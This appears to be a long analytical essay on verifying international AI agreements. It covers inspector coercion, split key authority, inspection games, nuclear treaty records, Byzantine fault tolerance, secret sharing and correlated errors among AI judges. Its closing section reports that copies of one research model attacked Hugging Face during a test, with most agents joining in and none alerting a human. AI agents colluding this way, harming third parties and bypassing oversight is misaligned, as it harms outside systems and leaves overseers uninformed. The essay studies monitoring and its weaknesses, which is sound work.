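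The duress key also conflicts with monitoring's reliance on signed evidence. A Verifier wants evidence that it can show to anyone, but a coercer who can check a signature knows whether the victim obeyed. The key therefore works only if outsiders cannot tell a duress signature from a normal one, and then a valid-looking verdict no longer proves anything to the public. I think the technique is more useful for confidential reports than for published verdicts. It does not help a company whose government orders it to switch off a machine, because officials can see whether the machine is off.

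### Inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. TIME reported that Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who gradually turned to spying to find what it was hiding.

Other governments had their own uses for what the inspectors found. American and UN officials said the United States had monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). Clinton administration officials described the intelligence they received as a byproduct of the inspections and denied that it was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

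Two months later, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) reported a separate operation in which American intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge and without benefit to it. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark. He said everything it did was to support UNSCOM's work, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

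If Gellman's account is correct, UNSCOM was deceived and the United States defected. The agents were presumably willing, so the operation is not a clear case of coercion. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, provided better evidence of pressure. Dagbladet's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002) reported him as saying that every permanent member of the Security Council except China had tried to pressure the inspectors. Iraq's foreign minister circulated that article and had an obvious interest in doing so. But BBC News also reported that Ekéus had complained on Swedish radio that the US had sought information about Iraq's security services and Saddam's whereabouts.

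Press reports said that intelligence from the inspections had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998, and the Arms Control Association wrote that the revelations may have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had withdrawn just before the strikes. Iraq refused to take UNSCOM back, and inspections resumed only in November 2002, under a new commission, according to UNA-UK. The spying gave Iraq a strong argument for keeping inspectors out, but it was not the only cause of the four-year gap, since Iraq had blocked inspectors long before the press reports.

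A UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel also stressed that monitoring should serve only to carry out the Security Council's resolutions. A UN salary makes an inspector less dependent on her government, though her relatives may still live under it. *A system overview* notes that the Prover could insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

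Mixed teams protect verdicts better than they protect secrets. Suppose that each of five inspectors independently has a 5% chance of working for an intelligence service. If a false pass needs all five signatures, the chance that all five are compromised is about 1 in 3 million. But one spy is enough for a leak, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

A team from five countries may also give five intelligence services access. The scheme must therefore limit what any inspector can see or carry out, as well as who joins the team. It also needs replacement inspectors ready, since the June order shows that a government can exclude people by nationality within hours.

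### Splitting authority across states

UN employment and mixed teams make individual inspectors harder to press. A scheme could also arrange its approvals so that nobody under a single government's control is able to comply with an improper order. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A government can compel only people, companies and equipment within its reach.
2. The scheme takes certain steps, such as accepting a false attestation or disabling a network tap, only if several parties approve.
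3. No single government can reach enough of those parties.
4. Parties outside its reach will recognise an improper request and refuse it.

If all four hold, no government can force such a step by itself.

Legal borders can make the first and third premises look safer than they are. An order to one American company cut off Fable 5 users around the world, and Chatham House points out that most countries depend on some part of the American technology stack, so a key holder in Geneva is not fully independent if her key is stored on an American cloud service.

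Allied governments may act together. Suppose each of three governments independently has a 10% chance of pressing its key holder to approve something false. The chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that they act together to do this, the total rises to about 5.1%. Adding another ally reduces the risk very little, so key holders should come from rival states.

A government can order its chipmakers, cloud companies and auditors to comply on the same day, so five approvals from one country may offer hardly more protection than one. It could also deceive foreign key holders, rather than coerce them, by falsely claiming an emergency, and they might approve its request in good faith. To reduce this risk, the scheme could require written reasons for each request and let each key holder examine the evidence separately.

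Requiring more approvals takes more time, which could be dangerous if someone is stealing a model's weights. It also creates a new form of pressure, because a government that can't force a step may still order its key holder to block one. If every holder must agree, every government has a veto. Temporary protective steps, such as preserving logs, should therefore need few approvals, while accusations and penalties should need more. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

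A state may never agree to let foreigners hold keys that affect its most valuable data centres. If it does agree, it can still expel the inspectors or cut the power to their equipment, and no arrangement of keys can prevent that.

The last objection narrows the conclusion but doesn't defeat it. Splitting authority cannot keep a powerful state in a scheme, but if the key holders are truly independent, it can stop that state from secretly obtaining a false approval on its own. The state would have to persuade a rival's key holder or obstruct the monitoring openly, in which case the other participants would at least know they had lost their evidence.

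## Participants who stop following the rules

A state that no longer wants to honour an agreement can break it secretly or openly stop cooperating. For example, a state that wants to train a forbidden model can disguise the training run as customer traffic while still admitting inspectors, or it can expel them. The other participants need ways to detect secret cheating, whereas an open exit is obvious at once and their response depends on what they had already prepared and learned. A state can also cheat secretly until it is ready to leave.

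### Making secret cheating a bad bet

A covert adversary, which Aumann and Lindell first described in 2007, cheats only if it expects to avoid detection, but it may accept some risk of being caught if the gain is large enough. A protocol against such an adversary therefore has a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

In one basic protocol, one party sends two encrypted versions of a program, and the other opens one at random to check it. A sender who has tampered with one version has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten versions, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to 90%. The protocol guarantees only a known chance of detection, so a sender who isn't caught may still learn the other side's secrets or distort the result.

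The rate a monitoring scheme needs depends on what the cheat stands to win and lose. Let $G$ be its gain if nobody notices, $L$ its loss if someone does, and $q$ the probability of detection. Cheating has a negative expected value when

$$(1-q)\,G - q\,L < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Only findings that hold up when the participant disputes them should count towards $q$. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a cheating participant has less to fear if it can blame a malfunction.

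Under the sampling rule from the first section, $k$ checks include at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the share of records that are false. We can use this rule to calculate how many checks are needed to meet this condition. The table assumes that one record in a thousand is false.

| Gain $G$ | Loss $L$ | Detection must exceed | Checks needed at $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
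| 10 | 40 | 20% | 224 |
| 1,000 | 40 | about 96% | 3,257 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 224 |

If the gain from breaking the rules is a hundred times larger, about fifteen times as many checks are needed, unless the penalty grows with it. Cankaya and colleagues note that the number of checks does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles, but this holds only while the share of false entries in the log stays the same. If the log grows tenfold and the forbidden run does not, that share falls to 0.01%, and the number of checks needed rises from 3,257 to about 32,600.

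The Prover also chooses how much to cheat. Suppose in the first case it halves the forbidden run and gains half as much. The 224 checks then have only a 10.6% chance of catching it, slightly below the 11.1% needed to deter it. If the gain always shrinks in proportion to the run, about 250 checks make every smaller run unprofitable too. The same reasoning gives 25,000 checks in the second case, though a small run may not be enough to obtain a very large gain.

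Better sampling helps only if participants have no easier way to cheat. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part, because a rational Prover will cheat there. If log checks catch 96% of violations but the Verifier has only a 15% chance of finding a secret data centre, the relevant $q$ is 15%. That is too low even for the first row of the table, unless the cost of building the secret site cancels out the gain from cheating.

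### When the Verifier can choose how often to look

So far the Verifier has inspected at a fixed rate. But inspections cost money and reduce goodwill, so the Verifier may be tempted to skip them. Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir. In a simple version, the Verifier chooses whether to inspect, and the other participant chooses whether to violate the rules. Suppose that an inspection lowers the Verifier's payoff by 1, an undetected violation lowers it by 20, and an inspection always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm. Each cell shows the Verifier's payoff first.

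| | Prover complies | Prover cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −40 |
| Verifier does not inspect | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

Neither side can settle on one option. If the Prover always complied, the Verifier would save money by never inspecting. The Prover would then start to cheat, the Verifier would resume inspecting, and the Prover would comply again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The Verifier inspects 20% of the time, which makes the Prover indifferent between complying and cheating. The Prover cheats 5% of the time, which makes the Verifier indifferent between paying 1 for an inspection and expecting to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 without one.

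Harsher penalties don't reduce cheating in this game. If the Prover's loss doubles to 80, the Verifier can inspect less often, about 11% of the time, but the Prover still cheats 5% of the time. Halving the amount each inspection subtracts from the Verifier's payoff lowers the cheating rate to 2.5%.

The Verifier does much better if it can commit in advance to inspecting 21% of the time. The Prover then expects to lose by cheating, so it complies, and the Verifier's expected loss falls to 0.21, from 1 in the original game. The commitment has to be believable, because once the Prover complies, each inspection looks like a waste. A treaty could fix the inspection rate and set the dates using jointly generated random numbers, so that no official could quietly skip inspections to save money.

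Real inspectors often have a limited number of visits, and the Prover can count them. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calculates how to spread $m$ inspections over $n$ periods. If the penalty for a detected violation is $b$ times the reward for a successful one, the Verifier should inspect in the first period with probability

$$\frac{s(n-1,\,m-1)}{s(n,\,m)}, \qquad s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}.$$

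With three inspections for twelve months and $b = 4$, this gives 115/740, or about 16%. This is lower than the 25% from an even spread because the Verifier does better to hold inspections back: once they run out, the Prover can break the rules without being caught. The schedule depends only on the periods and inspections left, so the Verifier can follow it without knowing whether it has already missed a violation.

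If the Verifier can commit to this schedule, the Prover complies as long as inspections remain. If an annual quota runs out at the end of October, the Prover can therefore cheat for the last two months of the year. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which predates the six-layer proposal and shares its lead author, gives annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections for the US–Russian missile treaties. Sampling a log is less exposed to this problem because the Verifier can choose its sample after the Prover has committed to the whole period's records.

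### What has to be true for deterrence to work

These calculations assume that the Verifier knows what the Prover wants, will detect a violation in time, and will punish it.

**Known payoffs.** Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements built on a proposed extra processor in AI chips, which could prove how the chips were used or block forbidden uses. In their model, two powers have agreed to restrain AI development, and each can defect and restart the race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth $U$, the race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability $d$, and the first to defect wins it with probability $r$ if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

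$$U\,(1-d)\,r < 1.$$

With $U = 1.5$ and $d = 10\%$, a state would defect only if it thought moving first gave it more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie consider such confidence unlikely if detection is fast. But if a state values winning at 2, the threshold falls to 56%, only about six percentage points above the chance the first defector has even when its rival responds immediately. A Verifier cannot measure whether a rival's leaders value winning at 1.5 or 2, and the next leaders may value it differently. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defection somewhat more tempting than in their model.

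Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that violations must be detected early enough for a rival to react. In the paper's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause work on more capable models, and either can secretly resume. If the follower resumes, it needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader, so detecting the violation in the thirteenth month is too late.

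Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 for an open race. The gain from successful cheating is therefore 0.7 and the loss if caught is 1.5, so the deterrence condition gives

$$q > \frac{0.7}{0.7+1.5} \approx 32\%.$$

Monitoring with a 32% chance of finding a secret program within 12 months is just enough to deter a rational follower. A follower that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, which is over four times as much as either country would be willing to pay for in this example.

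Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later needs less time to catch up. The follower needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. A rule that inspectors must find violations within a year would therefore be adequate on the first day but too slow a year later. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9. If the leader also needs two months to restart its own program, this happens earlier, after month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8.

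Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates rather than estimating them, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The underlying mechanism is more robust: if secret programs can catch up faster each year, a Verifier has to detect them faster each year.

**Credible punishment.** The main penalty in both models is that the rival abandons its own restraint. This threat is credible in Gan's example because a country that discovers a violation gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait. But when Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the scenario behind the model (80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed three-year pause), the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

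Aarne and Petrie reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes an agreement more stable, because defecting restarts a race that may kill the winner too. They assume that the other side always responds by racing, whereas Gan asks whether it would want to. I think Gan's question matters more to designers. If the only penalty is a race that everyone fears, a participant may cheat, betting that nobody will start one, so a scheme also needs penalties its members would be willing to impose. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests that the parties agree beforehand on graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or suspended market access.

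### If a lead in AI is decisive

If a government believes that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced model will gain lasting dominance, it will see an enormous gain from cheating. It may also expect to lose less if caught, because other states cannot impose sanctions on a state that already dominates them. Both changes push the detection probability needed to deter cheating towards 100%, which no amount of sampling can reach.

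Monitoring would also have to produce evidence of a forbidden run during training, while stopping the run still makes a difference. Daley argues that a scheme which detects the run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Unlike missiles, which inspectors can seal in a warehouse, a model is a file, and inspectors can't be sure of recovering every copy.

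A state that expects to win such a race may never join. Daley points out that warning weakens a first mover's advantage, so the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring, though the laggard would welcome it. In Gan's model, if two equally capable countries pause and merely pulling ahead is decisive, no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the cheater is ahead at once. An agreement between them can last until month 12.4 if only a 12-month lead is decisive, but it cannot start if a six-month lead is enough.

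One response is to use chips that block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more stable than verification alone if a brief violation could be decisive. But a state that secretly found a way around the block could build a large lead while its rivals were still blocked. Aarne and Petrie also argue that, with nearly real-time verification, a cheating state would have to complete its decisive move within hours, which they did not consider plausible in 2025.

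Whether cheating helps a follower depends on what counts as a "decisive" lead. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still reaches the final milestone second, because the leader does research faster once it restarts. The follower benefits only if it can use its temporary lead while it lasts. Governments that are unsure whether a lead would last have more reason to cooperate, and Daley considers warning-only agreements most plausible in that case. Under such an agreement, each side would declare large training runs in advance but could still go ahead with them.

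### The record of arms control

Nuclear treaties provide the best available evidence on whether monitoring catches states that cheat. Baker compares treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests.

| System | What it watches | What it caught | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards on nuclear material | Declared material and sites | North Korea's false account of its plutonium | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
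| Safeguards with an Additional Protocol | The same, with easier access to suspect sites | Undeclared nuclear activity in Iran | No major failure |
| The INF, START I and New START missile treaties | Declared missiles and bases, plus whatever satellites and spies can find | A banned Russian missile, according to the United States | No major failure |
| Test-ban sensors | Acoustic waves and airborne particles from explosions | All six North Korean tests | No clear case |

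The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the safeguards in the first two rows. In about 50 years, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. But seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), several of them at secret sites. Inspections apparently deterred cheating at inspected sites and drove it elsewhere, as Baker and colleagues' point about the weakest part would suggest.

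Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. The Additional Protocol, introduced in the late 1990s, makes it politically easier to inspect suspect sites, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. In Iran, inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. But these investigations can be slow. In 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether there was secret nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol.

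Developing a new missile requires test flights that other countries can track, which made the missile treaties easier to monitor. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile, and the United States later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, although the timing of the accusation leaves some doubt.

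This record is encouraging but limited, because the stronger systems faced very few known attempts at serious cheating and the table would not include violations that stayed secret. AI is also harder to observe from a distance than a nuclear explosion. Daley notes that a large computing cluster uses a lot of power and cooling, which helps outsiders find it, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. A satellite may locate the building without showing which of these is going on inside. A scheme that thoroughly checked declared data centres but could not find undeclared ones would be the AI equivalent of the old safeguards.

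### Leaving in the open

**North Korea, 2003.** North Korea's first safeguards inspections in the early 1990s revealed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy paused its known plutonium production for several years. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled the agency's cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had served the rest during an earlier withdrawal in 1993. Baker calls the exit procedurally questionable.

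The inspectors lost sight of about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which North Korea could extract plutonium for weapons. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The test-ban sensors could still detect that explosion and the five that followed, because the network worked without North Korea's cooperation.

**Iran, since 2022.** Iran had accepted extra monitoring under a 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. According to the IAEA (2025), the agency lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate as a result, and will not be able to restore it. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of what exists and where it is. New cameras can show what happens after a gap in the record, but not what someone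 made or moved during it.

In June 2025 the IAEA still had figures for Iran's enriched uranium. Iran then held 440 kg enriched to 60%, according to the EU's statement to the agency's board. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reported that by February 2026 the agency could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or location.

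The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. The IAEA (2026) reminded Tehran that verification in Iran was already overdue by the end of July 2025, and insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In November 2025 Iran declared that the agreement it had made with the agency in Cairo was terminated. A year later it had still not let inspectors see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Nobody can enforce the agency's right to inspect, and it has not inspected the bombed sites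 for 17 months.

**Russia, 2023.** New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side regularly told the other where its missiles and bombers were, and inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension. The United States lost the regular data and the prospect of new inspections. It could still see silos and bombers by satellite, but not how many warheads a missile carried. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but the United States could only partly check that it did.

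In all three cases, the monitors could still collect information from outside after they lost the access that depended on the departing state's consent. An AI scheme should therefore keep its own copies of chip inventories and past commitments outside the Prover's territory, and use satellite images and chip sales records to track data centres after an exit. A notice period also helps if monitoring continues until it ends, and it should last longer than the other members need to restart their own programs.

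When a participant leaves openly, the others can at least respond the same day, which a secret violation does not allow. But they risk all responding at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that members of an agreement based only on verification still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for forbidden work. If computing power has kept growing during a pause, each side will resume the race with more than it had before the pause.

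## How many compromised participants a scheme can survive

When one of several auditors stops responding or starts lying, the others can often continue working. The number of such failures a scheme can tolerate depends on whether its members need to agree on one verdict, keep a secret or stay able to act. Protecting one of these goals often weakens another. For example, requiring every member to sign a verdict prevents a few liars from issuing a false one, but it also lets any single member block a true one.

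### Three generals and one liar

The basic limit on agreement comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper describes generals camped around a city who communicate by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them are traitors. The central case is a commander sending an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

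Suppose an inspector reports "pass" or "fail" to two auditors, A and B, who then tell each other what they heard, and one of the three may be lying. A hears "pass" from the inspector, but B tells her the inspector said "fail". Either B is lying, and A should record the honest inspector's "pass", or B is honest and the inspector told them different things. A receives the same messages either way, so she has to record "pass" in both cases. By the same reasoning, B has to record the "fail" he heard. If the inspector was the liar, two honest auditors have recorded opposite verdicts.

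Further rounds of messages do not help. In general, a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to withstand $f$ liars. To see why six members cannot withstand two liars, suppose that some method allowed it. Three people could then each play two of the six roles. One liar among the three would control two roles, which the method tolerates, so three people could withstand one liar, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

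With a third auditor, C, the group can withstand one liar. Each auditor tells the other two what she heard from the inspector and then takes the majority of the three reports. If the inspector honestly reports "pass" and C lies about it, A still has two reports of "pass" and one of "fail". If the inspector is the liar, all three auditors have the same set of reports, so they reach the same verdict.

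Signatures change the result because B can no longer invent what the inspector said. If the inspector signed both a "pass" and a "fail", the auditors can show each other the two statements and fall back on a default verdict agreed in advance. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, the honest members can agree on what a sender said however many of the others lie. This guarantee fails for any member whose signing key is stolen. In the worst case, reaching exact agreement takes at least $f+1$ rounds of messages.

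Signatures do not help a member tell whether a colleague is silent or just slow. Lamport and colleagues assume that recipients can detect a missing message, which requires a deadline that honest messages always meet. An attacker who can delay messages can make honest members look absent. Without a reliable deadline, the $3f+1$ requirement applies again even if everyone signs. Computer scientists have known since 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the members ever decide, even if the only fault is one member crashing. A careful scheme therefore allows a missed deadline to postpone a verdict but never to produce two conflicting ones.

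### Seven members and a quorum of five

The $3f+1$ requirement follows from counting votes. Up to $f$ of the $n$ members may never answer, so the scheme must be able to act on $n-f$ signatures. But the missing members may be honest and slow, while $f$ of those who signed are compromised. Any two groups of $n-f$ members share at least $n-2f$ members. If that overlap is larger than $f$, it includes at least one honest member, who will not sign two conflicting verdicts. The scheme therefore needs $n-2f > f$, which means $n$ must be at least $3f+1$.

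With seven members and a quorum of five, any two quorums share at least $5+5-7=3$ members, so two liars cannot produce conflicting verdicts. Two silent members cannot block a verdict either, because five members remain. Three liars can produce conflicting verdicts by signing "pass" with two of the honest members and "fail" with the other two, which gives each verdict five signatures.

The quorum determines how many compromised members it takes to cause each kind of failure:

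| Quorum out of seven | Liars needed for two conflicting verdicts | Liars needed to sign a false verdict by themselves | Silent members needed to block a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

A quorum of five is the only one that can withstand either two liars or two silent members. Other quorums are still useful, such as four signatures for preserving logs and six for making a public accusation.

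These figures assume that honest members check the evidence for themselves. If all seven look at the same false display, as Bybit's signers did, they can reach a false verdict even if all are honest.

### Keeping a secret among several holders

A scheme may need to hold secrets, such as the key to sealed records or to a list of informants. If only one participant holds the key, that participant could leak it or lose it. Giving every participant a copy would prevent a loss, but any one of them could then leak it. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in 1979, divides the key among $n$ holders so that any $k$ of them can reconstruct it, while $k-1$ holders working together learn nothing about it.

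For two holders out of three, the method uses a straight line. Let the secret be 42, and do all arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The dealer picks a random slope, say 15, and gives holder number $x$ the value

$$f(x) = 42 + 15x,$$

so the three shares are 57, 72 and 87. Any two points fix the line and reveal its value at zero, which is 42. One point reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line through it. For a threshold of five, the dealer uses a curve of degree four, which takes five points to fix.

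If five of the seven shares are needed to open the records, four dishonest holders cannot open them together, and the members can still open them after losing two shares. Lowering the threshold to three would let the members lose four shares, but three dishonest holders could then open the records. Dishonest holders can also submit false shares. The dealer can guard against this by publishing commitments that let everyone check each share.

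Whoever reconstructs a signing key could keep it. Threshold signatures avoid this risk because the full key never exists in one place. Each member uses its share of the key to produce part of a signature, and any five parts combine into one ordinary signature that outsiders check with a single public key. In the simplest versions, the finished signature does not show which five members signed, so a scheme meant to hold signers responsible should also keep their individual signatures.

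Secure multi-party computation extends the idea from storing secrets to calculating with them. Suppose three companies want to publish their combined computing power without revealing their own figures. Each company splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two companies. Each company then publishes the sum of the numbers it holds, and the three sums add up to the combined figure.

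Even if three companies use a perfect protocol to compute their total number of chips, two of them can collude and subtract their own figures from the total to learn the third company's. The protocol also accepts whatever figures the companies enter, so if one company hides half its chips, the total will be wrong even though the protocol computed it correctly. Such protocols are often impractical for large computations, such as running a modern AI model on private data, because they require too much extra calculation and communication. Some protocols keep inputs private even if all but one party is corrupt, but a single corrupt party can stop them before the honest parties get a result.

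### Compromise that moves between members

An attacker can collect shares over time if an arrangement lasts for years. He might copy one member's share this year, lose access when that member replaces its computers, and move on to another member the next year. Even if only one member is compromised at a time, he could hold five shares after five years. Ordinary secret sharing is secure only if the attacker reaches fewer than $k$ holders during the secret's entire lifetime, which may be too much to expect for a sensitive, long-lived secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) addresses this problem by having the holders periodically renew their shares without changing the secret.

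In the example above, the holders could add a second line that passes through zero, such as $20x$. The new shares are 77, 15 and 50 (modulo 97), and any two of them still give 42. An attacker who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gets 2 instead of 42. Every holder contributes its own random line, so no single holder controls the change, and they all delete their old shares.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each year of copying each of seven members' shares, independently. Without renewal, he has a 10.6% chance of holding five shares after five years. If the members renew their shares every year and remove him from any machine he has entered, he needs to copy five in the same year, and his chance of doing so over the five years is less than 0.1%.

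Renewing a share doesn't help if the attacker is still in the machine, because he will copy the new share too. It also doesn't help if a government keeps pressuring a key holder, so the scheme must sometimes replace people as well as shares. An attacker could also disrupt the renewal. Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse point out in *APSS* that protocols that depend on timing are more vulnerable to attacks that slow computers or delay messages. Their protocol renews shares without timing assumptions and tolerates some attacks that time-dependent protocols cannot.

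### Independence matters as much as number

If each of seven members has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised at once, which is enough to defeat a quorum of five, is

$$1 - 0.9^7 - 7(0.1)(0.9^6) - 21(0.1^2)(0.9^5) \approx 2.6\%.$$

Now add a 5% chance of a single event that compromises four members together, such as a flaw in a chip they all use. The total rises to

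$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.026 \approx 7.4\%.$$

Most of the risk now comes from the common flaw, so adding members reduces the total only to a limited extent. A scheme with thirteen members can withstand four compromised ones, and the independent part of the risk falls to 0.6%. But if the common flaw reaches five of the thirteen, the total risk is still 5.6%. Keeping seven members and ensuring the flaw can reach only two of them gives a lower total risk of 4.5%.

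This suggests choosing members so that no single supplier, government, funder or AI model can compromise more than $f$ of them, where $f$ is the number of compromised members the scheme can withstand. If a group of seven can withstand two, it needs at least four suppliers, four jurisdictions and so on, with no more than two members depending on any one of them. Few schemes could satisfy this for AI chips today. Those that cannot should count members who share a chip supplier as one member for any claim that depends on the chip.

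AI inspectors make independence especially hard to judge, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 items, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, $\bar\phi = 0.391$, into a number of effective votes:

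$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, shows the same pattern and estimates that its 21 judge configurations are worth about 2.6 votes.

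Mixing model families reduces the correlation, from 0.53 within a family to 0.34 across families in *SynthAVE*. Whether this makes a pair of inspectors much safer is less clear. If two inspectors wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found much the same in tests of 15 open models, using simple classifiers that judged claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same amount, but shared false acceptances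 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, they rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A designer should therefore choose accurate inspectors first and diverse ones second. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among more accurate models. Even so, by the formula above, two inspectors with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 would share fewer false acceptances (5.5%) than two with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.26. But the remaining mistakes would be harder to notice, because the inspectors would rarely disagree about them.

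Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no answer key. The tester asks both inspectors about a claim and its opposite, for example that site X used more power than site Y and that it used less. If both inspectors accept both claims, they must have shared an error. The check misses an inspector that consistently gets the comparison backwards, so a pair that passes may still be unreliable.

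### Copies of one model

Many copies of the same model may not act as many independent inspectors. Some evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Of the 533 agents active on a shared message board during the attack, over 90% joined in. The investigators describe one agent that refused entirely. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found at most six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

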